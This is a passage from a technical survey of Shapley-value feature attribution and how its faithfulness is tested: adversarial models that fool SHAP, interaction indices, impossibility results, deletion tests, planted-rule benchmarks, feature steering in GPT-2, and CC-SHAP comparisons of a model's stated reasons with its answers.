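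SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When the harmless model used two features instead of one, the attack succeeded for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues attributed this to the requirement that SHAP scores add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread credit over several features. The disguised models built to fool SHAP also agreed with the original discriminatory model on only 75 to 91% of real cases, because the detector sometimes mistook real records for altered ones.

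Any model may behave differently on inputs it has never seen, so the underlying problem can occur without a planted detector. But the attack needs altered inputs that are easy to recognise, and it failed when the detector couldn't tell them from real ones. More realistic replacements should therefore make the attack harder.

Madsen and colleagues address this problem by changing the model. They trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to restore masked tokens, so prompts with masked tokens resemble its training data. They measure a token's effect by masking it and recording the change in an output token's logit, which is its raw score before conversion to a probability. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This fixes the problem for Steerling-8B, but not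 for models already trained without masks.

### What the average hides

In the earlier example of two redundant sentences, either one alone raised the probability of approval from 0.10 to 0.90, and each scored 0.40. If the probability instead rises to 0.90 only when both sentences are present, each still scores 0.40. Deleting one sentence would change the decision in the second case but not the first, and a bank couldn't tell from the scores which case it had.

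Shapley interaction indices recover this difference. For two players $i$ and $j$, the index averages how much more they add together than they add separately:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr]$$

The index is 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.10 = −0.80 for the redundant sentences and 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.10 = +0.80 for the sentences that the model needs together. A negative index means the inputs overlap, and a positive one means they depend on each other.

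There are many more interactions than inputs. Ten sentences form 45 pairs and 300 tokens form 44,850, not counting groups of three or more. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm for interactions of any size in tree-based models, but language models lack that tree structure, so analysts would have to estimate the indices by sampling.

Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the plain scores contain almost no information. If a model multiplies together independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, because $v$ is zero for every set except the full one. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input scores 0.5. They trace this to the additivity condition, which suits models that add up separate effects but has little justification for models that don't.

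Shapley scores also don't show how the order of the inputs affects the output. The orders of arrival in Shapley's formula are unrelated to the order of the sentences on the page. Given "He missed three payments. He has since repaid everything," a model may reach a different decision if the sentences are swapped. An analyst could compare the scores for both arrangements, but neither set alone shows that the arrangement mattered.

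Shapley scores also leave out the steps between input and output. The value function depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, so two models that give the same output for every input have the same Shapley scores, even if one calculates a ratio of debt to income and the other looks the applicant up in a memorised table. At best, the scores can identify which inputs mattered, but not how the model used them.

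### Predicting what a change would do

A rejected applicant would probably like to know whether a slightly higher income would help. Kumar and colleagues use a one-line model to show how a SHAP score can mislead on such questions. The model is $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with $x=1$ gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so the SHAP score is +2. The output is already at its peak, so any change in $x$ lowers it, even though the large positive score might suggest that raising $x$ further would help.

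*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency condition with the average output as the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds together separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

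In their set-up, a user looks at a feature's score and has to decide between two hypotheses about how the model responds when that feature moves a little, for example that the output rises or that it falls. Specificity is the worst-case probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. The theorem is that, for any way of reading the scores,

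$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

which a user could match by tossing a coin.

If a model has a single feature, that feature's score at $x$ must be $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$. Two models can have the same output at $x$ even if one rises around $x$ and the other falls. Changing each model far from $x$ can also give them the same average without affecting their behaviour near $x$. Their scores are then equal, so a user can't tell from the score whether the model rises or falls around $x$.

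The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously (or at least takes more than a few values), that the baseline data includes values outside the small range in question, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and another way outside it. Neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and SHAP does give the right answer for them. A token that is either present or masked has only two states, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly to deletions from a prompt.

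It is also a worst-case result, and SHAP might do better on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used SHAP scores to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. In almost every experiment, the guesses were close to random. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets.

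They propose skipping the scores and running the model on the changes one cares about. If the output can't jump too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects detected. Testing one specific change, such as a 10% higher income, takes only one or two runs.

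### Credit for irrelevant features

The most sweeping criticism of SHAP comes from a group around Joao Marques-Silva, who works on explanations with logical guarantees. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) start from sets of features that guarantee a prediction. If the features in such a set keep their values, changing the others cannot alter the output. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set with no unnecessary members, and irrelevant otherwise. They assume every combination of feature values is possible and equally likely.

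*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a model with two features, each 0 or 1. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. In the input to be explained, both features are 1, so the first alone guarantees the output and the second is irrelevant.

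| Known features | none | first | second | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

The first feature decides the output, but its Shapley score is 0 because it adds 0.25 when it comes first and −0.25 when it comes second. The irrelevant second feature adds 0.50 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so it gets a score of 0.25 and all the credit.

The scores in this example are exact, so more sampling wouldn't help. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that every tool based on these scores is "fundamentally flawed".

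Changing the first feature to 0 raises the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing the second to 0 leaves it at 1. A bank that used the scores to find what drove this decision would therefore focus on the wrong feature. A defender of SHAP could reply that 0.25 is the right answer to a different question, namely how learning a feature's value changes the expected output. Someone who knows nothing about the input expects an output of 0.75, and learning that the second feature is 1 raises this to 1.25. That is true, but few people read the scores this way.

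The critics have since narrowed their claim. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the value function, not Shapley's formula, and propose new value functions that avoid all the known bad cases. *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same position. One such function, which follows from their definition of relevance, sets $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and to 0 if they don't. In the example, the first feature then scores 1 and the second scores 0. Adding an irrelevant feature to a set that doesn't guarantee the prediction never produces one that does, so an irrelevant feature always scores 0.

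This repairs the ranking, but Huang and Marques-Silva note that deciding whether a feature is relevant is computationally hard in general, although it is manageable for decision trees. For a language model it is probably hopeless, since other text in the prompt could override almost any sentence. The repair also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the guarantee has to hold for every combination of values, including impossible loan files.

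Most of these criticisms still allow a narrower claim, that an input added a certain amount, on average, to a stated output relative to a stated baseline. Kumar et al. and Bilodeau et al. both recommend starting with a specific question and choosing a method suited to it.

### Fraud analysts and eight versions of SHAP

Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent, yet relied on them to judge whether a model was ready for use. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice of value function matters to people who have to decide cases. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, credit, home loans, income and card fraud.

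To keep sampling noise out of the comparison, the researchers used the same kind of neural network to estimate the scores under all eight rules for absent inputs. Each participant saw a case's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley scores, with short written reasons. The layout never changed and the order was random. Participants then marked the case as a risk or not, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

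The results below are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For the clarity measure, 1 is the average over all explanations.

| Rule for absent inputs | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Baseline of column means | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Average over the data | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
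| Average over the data, each column separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional average | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with chosen outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No rule reliably improved accuracy, but several made participants more confident. The conditional average raised the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence by 58% without improving accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without making better decisions. The accuracy estimates have standard errors of around 0.2, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. Only five participants were professionals, so the results apply more to people familiar with machine learning than to fraud teams.

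Standard computed measures of explanation quality didn't predict these ratings. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features, which researchers often assume are easier to read, were associated with lower confidence. The zero baseline did best of the eight on a deletion test, which removes the top-ranked features and measures the effect on the model, but participants found it the least clear.

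## How attribution scores are tested

The most common check on an attribution is the deletion test, on which the zero baseline did best. It removes the top-ranked inputs and measures how much the output changes. If the output hardly changes, the explanation probably picked the wrong inputs. The test needs only the model, so researchers can run it on almost anything, but it gives them no independent answer to compare the result with. Some researchers therefore build a known answer into the data or a network's weights. Others directly change a model's internal features.

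### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

DeYoung and colleagues gave the deletion test its standard form in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark of language tasks in which people had marked the passages that justify each label. It has two measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k=v(N)-v(N\setminus T_k),\qquad \text{sufficiency}_k=v(N)-v(T_k)$$

Here $v$ is the probability of the answer that the model gives to the full input, $N$ is the set of all inputs, and $T_k$ contains the $k$ inputs with the highest scores. Comprehensiveness is the drop in $v$ from deleting those inputs, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop in $v$ from keeping only those inputs, so lower is better, despite the name. Researchers usually average each measure over several values of $k$, such as the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens.

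A deletion curve plots $v$ as inputs are removed one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. If the ranking is good, the output falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts with no inputs and adds them in the same order.

In the three-sentence loan prompt, the probability of approval is 0.80. Deleting A lowers it by 0.60, and keeping only A lowers it by 0.50. The table compares three possible rankings.

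| Ranking | Comprehensiveness of top sentence | Sufficiency of top sentence | Deletion curve | Average height of curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 |
| B, A, C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.28 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.48 |

The Shapley scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0 produce the first ranking, which does best on every measure. Scores of 0.69, 0.01 and 0 would do equally well, because these measures use only the order of the scores.

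Redundant inputs are harder to test with a single deletion. When sentences A and B contain the same decisive fact, each has a Shapley score of 0.40, but deleting A changes nothing because B still supplies the fact, so the score looks wrong. Deleting more than one sentence solves this problem. If the prompt also has an irrelevant sentence C, deleting in the order A, B, C gives outputs of 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.10, starting with the full prompt. The order A, C, B keeps the output at 0.90 for one more step. Shapley scores rank A and B above C, while leave-one-out gives all three sentences a score of zero, so its ranking is arbitrary.

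### Overlap with Shapley's formula

Part of what a deletion test measures is already in the Shapley score. In the three-sentence prompt, A's score is

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13\,[v(A)-v(\emptyset)]+\tfrac13\,[v(N)-v(N\setminus A)]+\text{two middle terms.}$$

The bracket $v(N)-v(N\setminus A)$ is A's comprehensiveness, 0.60. The bracket $v(A)-v(\emptyset)$ is the total of 0.70 minus A's sufficiency of 0.50, or 0.20. So two-thirds of the weight in A's score is on quantities that the test also measures. With $n$ inputs, these two terms have a weight of only $1/n$ each, so the exact overlap shrinks as prompts get longer. But the remaining terms, like the drops in a deletion curve, are also differences between outputs on partial prompts.

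The deletion test favors Shapley rankings over gradient-based ones because Shapley scores, like the test, use partial prompts, and gradients don't. The test can still expose a Shapley ranking that rests on too few samples, or one whose averaged scores poorly predict the effect of a deletion. But it can't expose an error that the scores and the test share. For example, if deleting words turns a prompt into gibberish and the model reacts to the gibberish, the SHAP scores and the deletion test may agree and both be wrong about the original prompt.

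### Retraining, masked training and softer deletion

Hooker and colleagues addressed the problem of unfamiliar inputs in 2019 with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They removed the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, then trained a new network on the altered training images. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, if its accuracy falls, the missing pixels must have carried useful information.

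Retraining has a drawback because the explanation was about the original network. Suppose the bank's model relies on sentence A and ignores a redundant sentence B. A model retrained without A would learn to use B, its accuracy would stay the same, and a correct explanation would fail the test. F-Fidelity, a 2025 method from Zheng and colleagues, instead fine-tunes the existing model on altered inputs. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) object in *ICE* that an auditor needs to know about the model in use, not a version that has learned to handle missing inputs.

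Steerling-8B, from Madsen and colleagues, needs no retraining even when the test masks most of a prompt, because its training masked anything from none of a text to all of it. Their definition of faithfulness requires validity, meaning that training covered the altered inputs used in the test, and agreement, meaning that the scores predict the observed change to within a stated tolerance.

Agreement is a stricter test than a deletion curve because it requires the sizes of the scores to be right. How strict it is depends on which deletions are tested. Steerling-8B's leave-one-out scores are exactly right for single deletions by definition, but if two sentences are redundant, the scores would wrongly predict that deleting both has no effect.

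*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) changed how the test removes a token. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the new method sets a random share of them to zero. For comprehensiveness, a token with a score of 0.9 loses about 90% of its numbers and a token with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%. For sufficiency, the same tokens keep about 90% and 10%. Every token stays at least partly in place, and the sizes of the scores affect the result.

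The metrics were judged by diagnosticity, how often a metric scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, with 0.5 as chance. No explanations were known to be faithful, so the output of five attribution methods stood in for faithful explanations and random scores stood in for unfaithful ones. Across four datasets, softer deletion raised average diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency.

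That is an improvement, but it only brings the measures to around chance. The attribution methods may be partly responsible, since even a sound metric wouldn't rate them above random scores if they are no better. Softer deletion would also give full marks on both tests to an explanation that scored every token 1, because everything would be removed in one test and kept in the other. The results therefore depend on how researchers scale the scores beforehand.

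### Comparing explanations with random ones

Deleting almost anything from a text tends to hurt the prediction, so a high comprehensiveness score may reflect general damage. Basu and Chakraborty deal with this by testing each explanation against 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. They keep the top 20% of tokens, alter the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{s(\text{kept tokens})-s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input})-s(\text{empty input})}$$

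Here $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. In the paper's example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, against 0.50 for an empty review. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which retains 0.22 of the original 0.28 gain over the empty review, or 79%. If that beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the explanation has a win rate of 92%. Random choice would achieve a win rate of 50%.

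The test has two versions. One deletes the unwanted tokens. The other, called retrieval infill, replaces them with tokens from other examples after filtering out words that reveal a label. Infill keeps the text at its normal length, but the result doesn't read like normal prose. In the film example, infill lowers retention from 79% to 39% and the win rate from 92% to 68%.

The main experiment tested explanations based on attention or gradients, using seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations had win rates below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations "anti-faithful", but 16 of the 18 had win rates between 40 and 50%, so most could fairly be described as little different from random.

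The choice between deletion and infill sometimes changed the results substantially. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, it had 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with infill. On long film reviews, infill usually gave the higher win rate, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little that resembles a review. Switching between the two methods moved five of the 28 comparisons for attention across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

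These experiments didn't include SHAP. The most similar method they included was LIME, which was tested on BERT along with three others. LIME's explanations were significantly better than random for 11.4% of short film reviews and for none of the examples in four other datasets. The zeros are weaker evidence against LIME than they seem, because with 100 random sets per example and a statistical correction for about 500 examples, the procedure can't produce any figure between zero and about 10%.

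Basu and Chakraborty also applied ERASER's comprehensiveness and their own test to the reasoning steps of larger models. The two tests gave conflicting results in 53 cases, and in 49 of them only ERASER's result was positive. In one, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, which would look like excellent evidence of faithfulness on its own, but the steps picked out in the explanation beat random steps only 19% of the time.

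### KernelSHAP against leave-one-out

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested SHAP directly on "System 1" models, which are language models that write no text. They take an input and a question with fixed options, and return a probability for each option after a single pass through the network. This makes them convenient for SHAP, because $v$ is already a number and each run takes little compute.

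The test used 100 inputs. Sixty were pairs of sentences, for which the model had to judge whether one follows from the other, and forty were invented emergency-room notes that it had to sort by urgency. Delaunay presented each input both as a choice among three options and as a yes-or-no question. KernelSHAP sampled up to 512 subsets of the words. The table gives comprehensiveness for Tev1-0.8B, the model that Delaunay examined most closely.

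| Ranking of words | Inference, three options | Inference, yes or no | Triage, three options | Triage, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.195 | 0.156 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.466 | 0.433 | 0.382 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.569 | 0.464 | 0.455 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.563 | 0.453 | 0.422 |

KernelSHAP beat leave-one-out in all four columns, and its deletion curves also fell faster. The advantage held across six decision models and was statistically clear. It was fairly small for the extra computation required, since leave-one-out achieved between 76 and 95% of KernelSHAP's lead over random with a fraction of the computation. LIME did slightly better than KernelSHAP on this measure.

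Leave-one-out goes wrong on one of the triage notes, which describes sudden facial droop and slurred speech. The model gave a probability of 0.987 that the patient needed immediate care. Because several words point to a stroke, deleting any one of them changed the probability by less than 0.01. The five words with the highest leave-one-out scores included "glasses" and "arrived". KernelSHAP's top five included "slurred", "sudden" and "droop", but also "ambulance", which came from a sentence Delaunay had added as a distraction.

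Leave-one-out did worse than KernelSHAP on the deletion test but agreed better with people. On the three-option inference questions, human annotators had highlighted 59% of leave-one-out's top words, compared with 57% of KernelSHAP's. On the triage notes, 55% of leave-one-out's top words were in the sentences that contained the medical evidence, compared with 48% of KernelSHAP's. Someone who judged the two methods by how sensible their answers looked would therefore have picked leave-one-out.

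Delaunay repeated the comprehensiveness test on the same rankings with a mask symbol in place of each deleted word. On the three-option inference questions, KernelSHAP's score fell from 0.658 to 0.584, and the score for random rankings rose from 0.195 to 0.297. The gap between them shrank by more than a third, although neither the model nor the explanations had changed.

Delaunay also checked how well KernelSHAP's additive model fitted the outputs it was built from. On the yes-or-no inference questions, it typically explained about 3% of the variation. A ranking can evidently do well on a deletion test even when the scores behind it barely describe the behavior of the model being explained. This may not matter for a list of the top five words, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to read "+0.15" as the amount a word contributed to the output.

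The audit also compared SHAP scores computed on probabilities with scores computed on log-odds. For all six decision models, each version did slightly better when the deletion test measured the quantity that version was computed on. The differences were not statistically significant, but they are consistent with deletion tests favouring scores computed on the quantity they measure.

### Rules with known answers

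To get an independent answer, Delaunay hid code words in routine medical notes and added a rule to the question. One note about a minor sunburn contains the word "saffron", and the rule tells the model to classify any note with that word as urgent. Without the rule, the model would give such a note almost no chance of being urgent, so a faithful explanation should rank the code word first.

Other rules used more than one code word, and applied either if any one of them appeared or only if both did. Delaunay first checked whether the models followed the rules. The two smallest mostly didn't, while those with at least 3 billion parameters did 85 to 96% of the time. The explanations covered only cases in which the model had followed the rule. The table gives the share of true code words among the top-ranked words, counting as many top-ranked words as there were code words.

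| Rule | Random | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Either of two | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Any of three | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Both of two | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| One code word, with a decoy | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

When any one of several code words was enough to trigger the rule, KernelSHAP found nearly all of them, while leave-one-out missed about a third. This is the same redundancy problem as in the loan prompt, but in trained models. LIME had matched or beaten KernelSHAP in the deletion test, but it found only half the code words under the any-of-three rule. LIME gives most weight to versions of the text with few words missing, and in those versions the remaining code words usually still trigger the rule.

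KernelSHAP's scores didn't distinguish rules that needed only one of two words from rules that needed both, but the sign of the Shapley interaction index nearly always did. Computing only the part of the index in which all other words are absent takes less compute, with just four runs of the model. When the true code words were supplied, the sign of this part was right in 98 to 100% of cases.

Delaunay then had four other models, which were not given the rule, predict Tev1-0.8B's decisions on 55 notes. Gemma4-31B was right 80% of the time both with no explanation and with SHAP scores. Adding the signs of the interactions raised this to 98%. A second model's accuracy rose from 75% to 96%, but accuracy barely changed for the other two.

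The LIBERTy benchmark (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations in terms of concepts, such as a job applicant's gender or experience, instead of single words. It builds the correct answers into the process that generates the text. An earlier benchmark, CEBaB, used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one thing, such as the reviewer's opinion of the food. It treated the difference in a model's output between the original and the rewritten review as the concept's true effect. Toker and colleagues consider human rewrites costly and imperfect, since a writer may also change other things.

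Some tests start from a structural causal model, an explicit set of rules for how concepts depend on one another and shape the text. In a CV, education might affect which jobs a person has held. Changing the applicant's education in the causal model therefore changes the jobs too, and a language model then writes the new CV. The original and new CVs form a structural counterfactual pair. Both are fluent, so the test avoids the gibberish that deleting words can produce.

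Toker and colleagues built three such datasets, on diagnosing disease, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence, and used them to test explanation methods on five models. They found that the methods had considerable room for improvement and that proprietary models were much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of post-training.

The reference effect in LIBERTy includes everything that follows from a change. If a model reads only the job history, changing education can still alter its output by altering the jobs. An explanation that gives education no credit would then disagree with the benchmark, even though it correctly describes what the model reads. This is the same issue as in the postcode dispute, and the benchmark suits people who want to know the wider effect.

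### Networks with hand-set weights

Planting a rule in the data doesn't guarantee that a model follows it in the intended way. A model trained on an "either word" rule might react to only one of the words, and an explanation that correctly named only that word would be marked down. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed an image dataset in which objects at the centre and at the edge both counted towards the label. A network reached 100% accuracy on it by using the objects at the edge and ignoring those in the centre.

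One test uses a network whose weights were set by hand. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and it identifies the most common foreground colour in an image. It detects each colour, counts the pixels, and turns the counts into probabilities. Every coloured pixel therefore matters equally, with pixels of the chosen colour raising its probability and pixels of other colours lowering it. An attribution passes if its F1 score against this known answer is at least 0.5. The F1 score combines how much of the credit falls on relevant pixels with how many of those pixels get credit.

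DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks, passed Zhang and colleagues' test when they ignored the signs of its scores, but failed when they checked positive and negative scores separately. A score's sign is meant to show whether a pixel raises or lowers the model's output, yet DeepSHAP often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colours. The approximation may be at fault rather than Shapley values themselves, which the experiment didn't compute exactly.

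The choice of baseline also determined whether integrated gradients passed on this network. The method adds up gradients on the way from a baseline image to the real one. It passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey, and failed when the baseline was pure black, a common default.

A failure here is more informative than a success. Developers usually present attribution methods as working for a whole class of networks, so a failure on one network in that class refutes the claim. A success shows only that the method works for counting coloured pixels. Trained language models differ from this network in many ways, and Zhang and colleagues studied no transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Delaunay's code-word tests are closer to real use because they use real models, but detecting "saffron" is much simpler than assessing a loan application.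 A result from such tests is most likely to carry over to a real model when its cause is known and also occurs in that model, as with redundancy.

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to evaluate the deletion test. They ranked attribution methods by how well the methods' results matched the known answer, ranked them again by their scores on common perturbation tests, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They then repeated this with a version of the network that behaves unpredictably on colours it was not designed to handle, as a trained network might.

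| Perturbation test | Correlation with true ranking, original network | Correlation, network unpredictable on new colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the change in output matches the sum of their scores. Unlike the other two tests, it uses the sizes of the scores, and its results came closest to the truth in both networks. Insertion results had almost no relation to the truth in the network that responds to unknown colours. Even in the original network, which ignores unknown colours, deletion results had a correlation of 0.61 with the truth, so a deletion test will sometimes rank the worse of two methods higher.

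### Steering features inside a model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tests SHAP scores by changing a model's internal activity instead of deleting parts of its input. The model was GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and the texts were one-sentence film reviews. A sparse autoencoder split the activity at the model's seventh layer into 32,768 features. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from these features whether a review is positive. SHAP then scored each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction.

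For the main test they kept 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5% of reviews. They steered each one, which means raising its activity by a set amount while GPT-2 was running, and recorded how far this shifted GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They compared these shifts with the SHAP scores in two ways:

- **Importance** ignores signs. It is the rank correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP score and the size of its steering effect.
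- **Direction** keeps the signs. It is high if features with positive scores push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" and features with negative scores push it towards "awful".

SHAP's importance ranking correlated with the ranking of effects at 0.256 when the probe was linear and 0.279 when it was a small neural network, so it accounts for only about 7 or 8% of the variation in the ranking of effects. The correlations for direction were −0.054 and −0.157, neither distinguishable from zero. In smaller samples of 20 features, none of the correlations remained significant after statistical correction.

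The SHAP scores explained the probe's output, but the steering effects were measured in GPT-2. A probe can use information that GPT-2 doesn't use, so even perfect SHAP scores for the probe might predict GPT-2's behaviour badly. The low correlations could therefore come from SHAP, the probe, or both.

The result for direction also has a more mundane explanation. The linear probe's own weights predicted direction fairly well, with a correlation of 0.410, so the information was there. The SHAP scores in this test were averages over 2,000 reviews, and for a linear probe the average score of feature $j$ is

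$$\Phi_j=w_j\,(\bar{x}_j-\mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average activity in those reviews, and $\mu_j$ is its average in 100 background reviews. Both sets of reviews are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is mostly noise and its sign is close to a coin toss. Multiplying by it scrambles the sign of $w_j$. A feature that strongly favours "wonderful" can get a negative average score simply because it happened to be a little more active in the background sample.

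Scores for single reviews avoid this averaging. The researchers set features to zero one at a time in 100 reviews and compared the effects with each review's own SHAP scores. Among features active in the review, the correlation for direction was 0.144 with the linear probe and 0.094 with the neural network. Both are weak but positive, whereas the averaged scores gave −0.311 and −0.438. For importance, the averaged scores had the higher correlations, at 0.285 against 0.202 with the linear probe and 0.371 against 0.077 with the neural network.

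The researchers also compared SHAP with two gradient-based methods. With the neural-network probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, well above any method's correlation with the steering effects. Agreement among the methods does not confirm that their rankings are correct, because methods that make similar assumptions can share the same mistakes.

Finally, the researchers changed the sentiment of sentences by a known edit, either adding a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence or deleting a sentence's only emotional word. They then tested whether SHAP ranked the features whose activity had changed above those whose activity had not. For added clauses, a changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. For deleted words, the figure was 52%, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77%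 of those cases. The researchers suspect that deleting a word shifts many features slightly, each by too little to detect.

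## Comparing a model's stated reasons with Shapley scores

Deletion tests and planted rules check whether an attribution is faithful, but researchers also use attributions to check a model's written explanation of its answer. CC-SHAP, from Parcalabescu and Frank, computes Shapley scores for the answer and for the explanation, then measures how similar the two sets are. Other researchers record which inputs the model's explanation lists as important, then alter those inputs to see whether the answer changes.

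### From two sets of scores to one number

CC-SHAP has five steps:

1. Compute the Shapley score of every input token for the answer, using the probability of the answer as the value function.
2. Do the same for each token of the explanation, using the probability of that token given the text before it.
3. For each output token, divide the scores by the sum of their absolute values. This turns them into shares that keep their signs.
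4. Average the shares over all the tokens of the explanation.
5. Take the cosine similarity between the answer's shares and the explanation's shares.

If $\phi_j^t$ is the score of input token $j$ for output token $t$, and the explanation has $T$ tokens, then

$$r_j^t=\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i|\phi_i^t|},\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_j^t,\qquad \text{CC-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_j a_j c_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}},$$

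where $a_j$ is token $j$'s share in the answer and $c_j$ its share in the explanation. The result is 1 if the inputs contributed to both in the same proportions, and −1 if every contribution had the opposite sign.

In the three-sentence loan prompt, the repayment record (A), the income (B) and the best time to phone (C) had Shapley scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0 for the answer "approve". Dividing by their sum gives shares of 0.571, 0.429 and 0. Suppose the explanation has only two tokens, one with shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and the other with 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Their averages are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so

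$$\text{CC-SHAP}=\frac{0.571\times0.1+0.429\times0.2+0\times0.7}{0.714\times0.735}\approx0.27.$$

The score is low because the explanation drew mostly on the sentence about phoning, which had no effect on the answer.

Step 3 makes the two sets comparable but discards their overall sizes. A word whose probability barely depends on the application counts as much as one that depends on it heavily. The software catches only the rare tokens with almost no input contribution. The shares also leave out the request for an explanation and, in the post-hoc case, the answer. If the explanation depends almost entirely on the word "approve", CC-SHAP compares only the small influence the application still has.

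Sampling error is another concern. For an input of $p$ tokens, Parcalabescu and Frank sample $2p+1$ subsets, or 201 for a 100-token prompt. With about that many subsets, rankings in Yang and colleagues' restaurant-review experiment barely agreed between runs. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent, they pull the cosine similarity towards zero. Parcalabescu and Frank repeated one task three times with seven models and found that CC-SHAP varied very little, but they averaged the results over 100 examples. The individual scores, which a bank would need to check one rejection, can still vary when the average is steady.

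### Eleven models under the same tests

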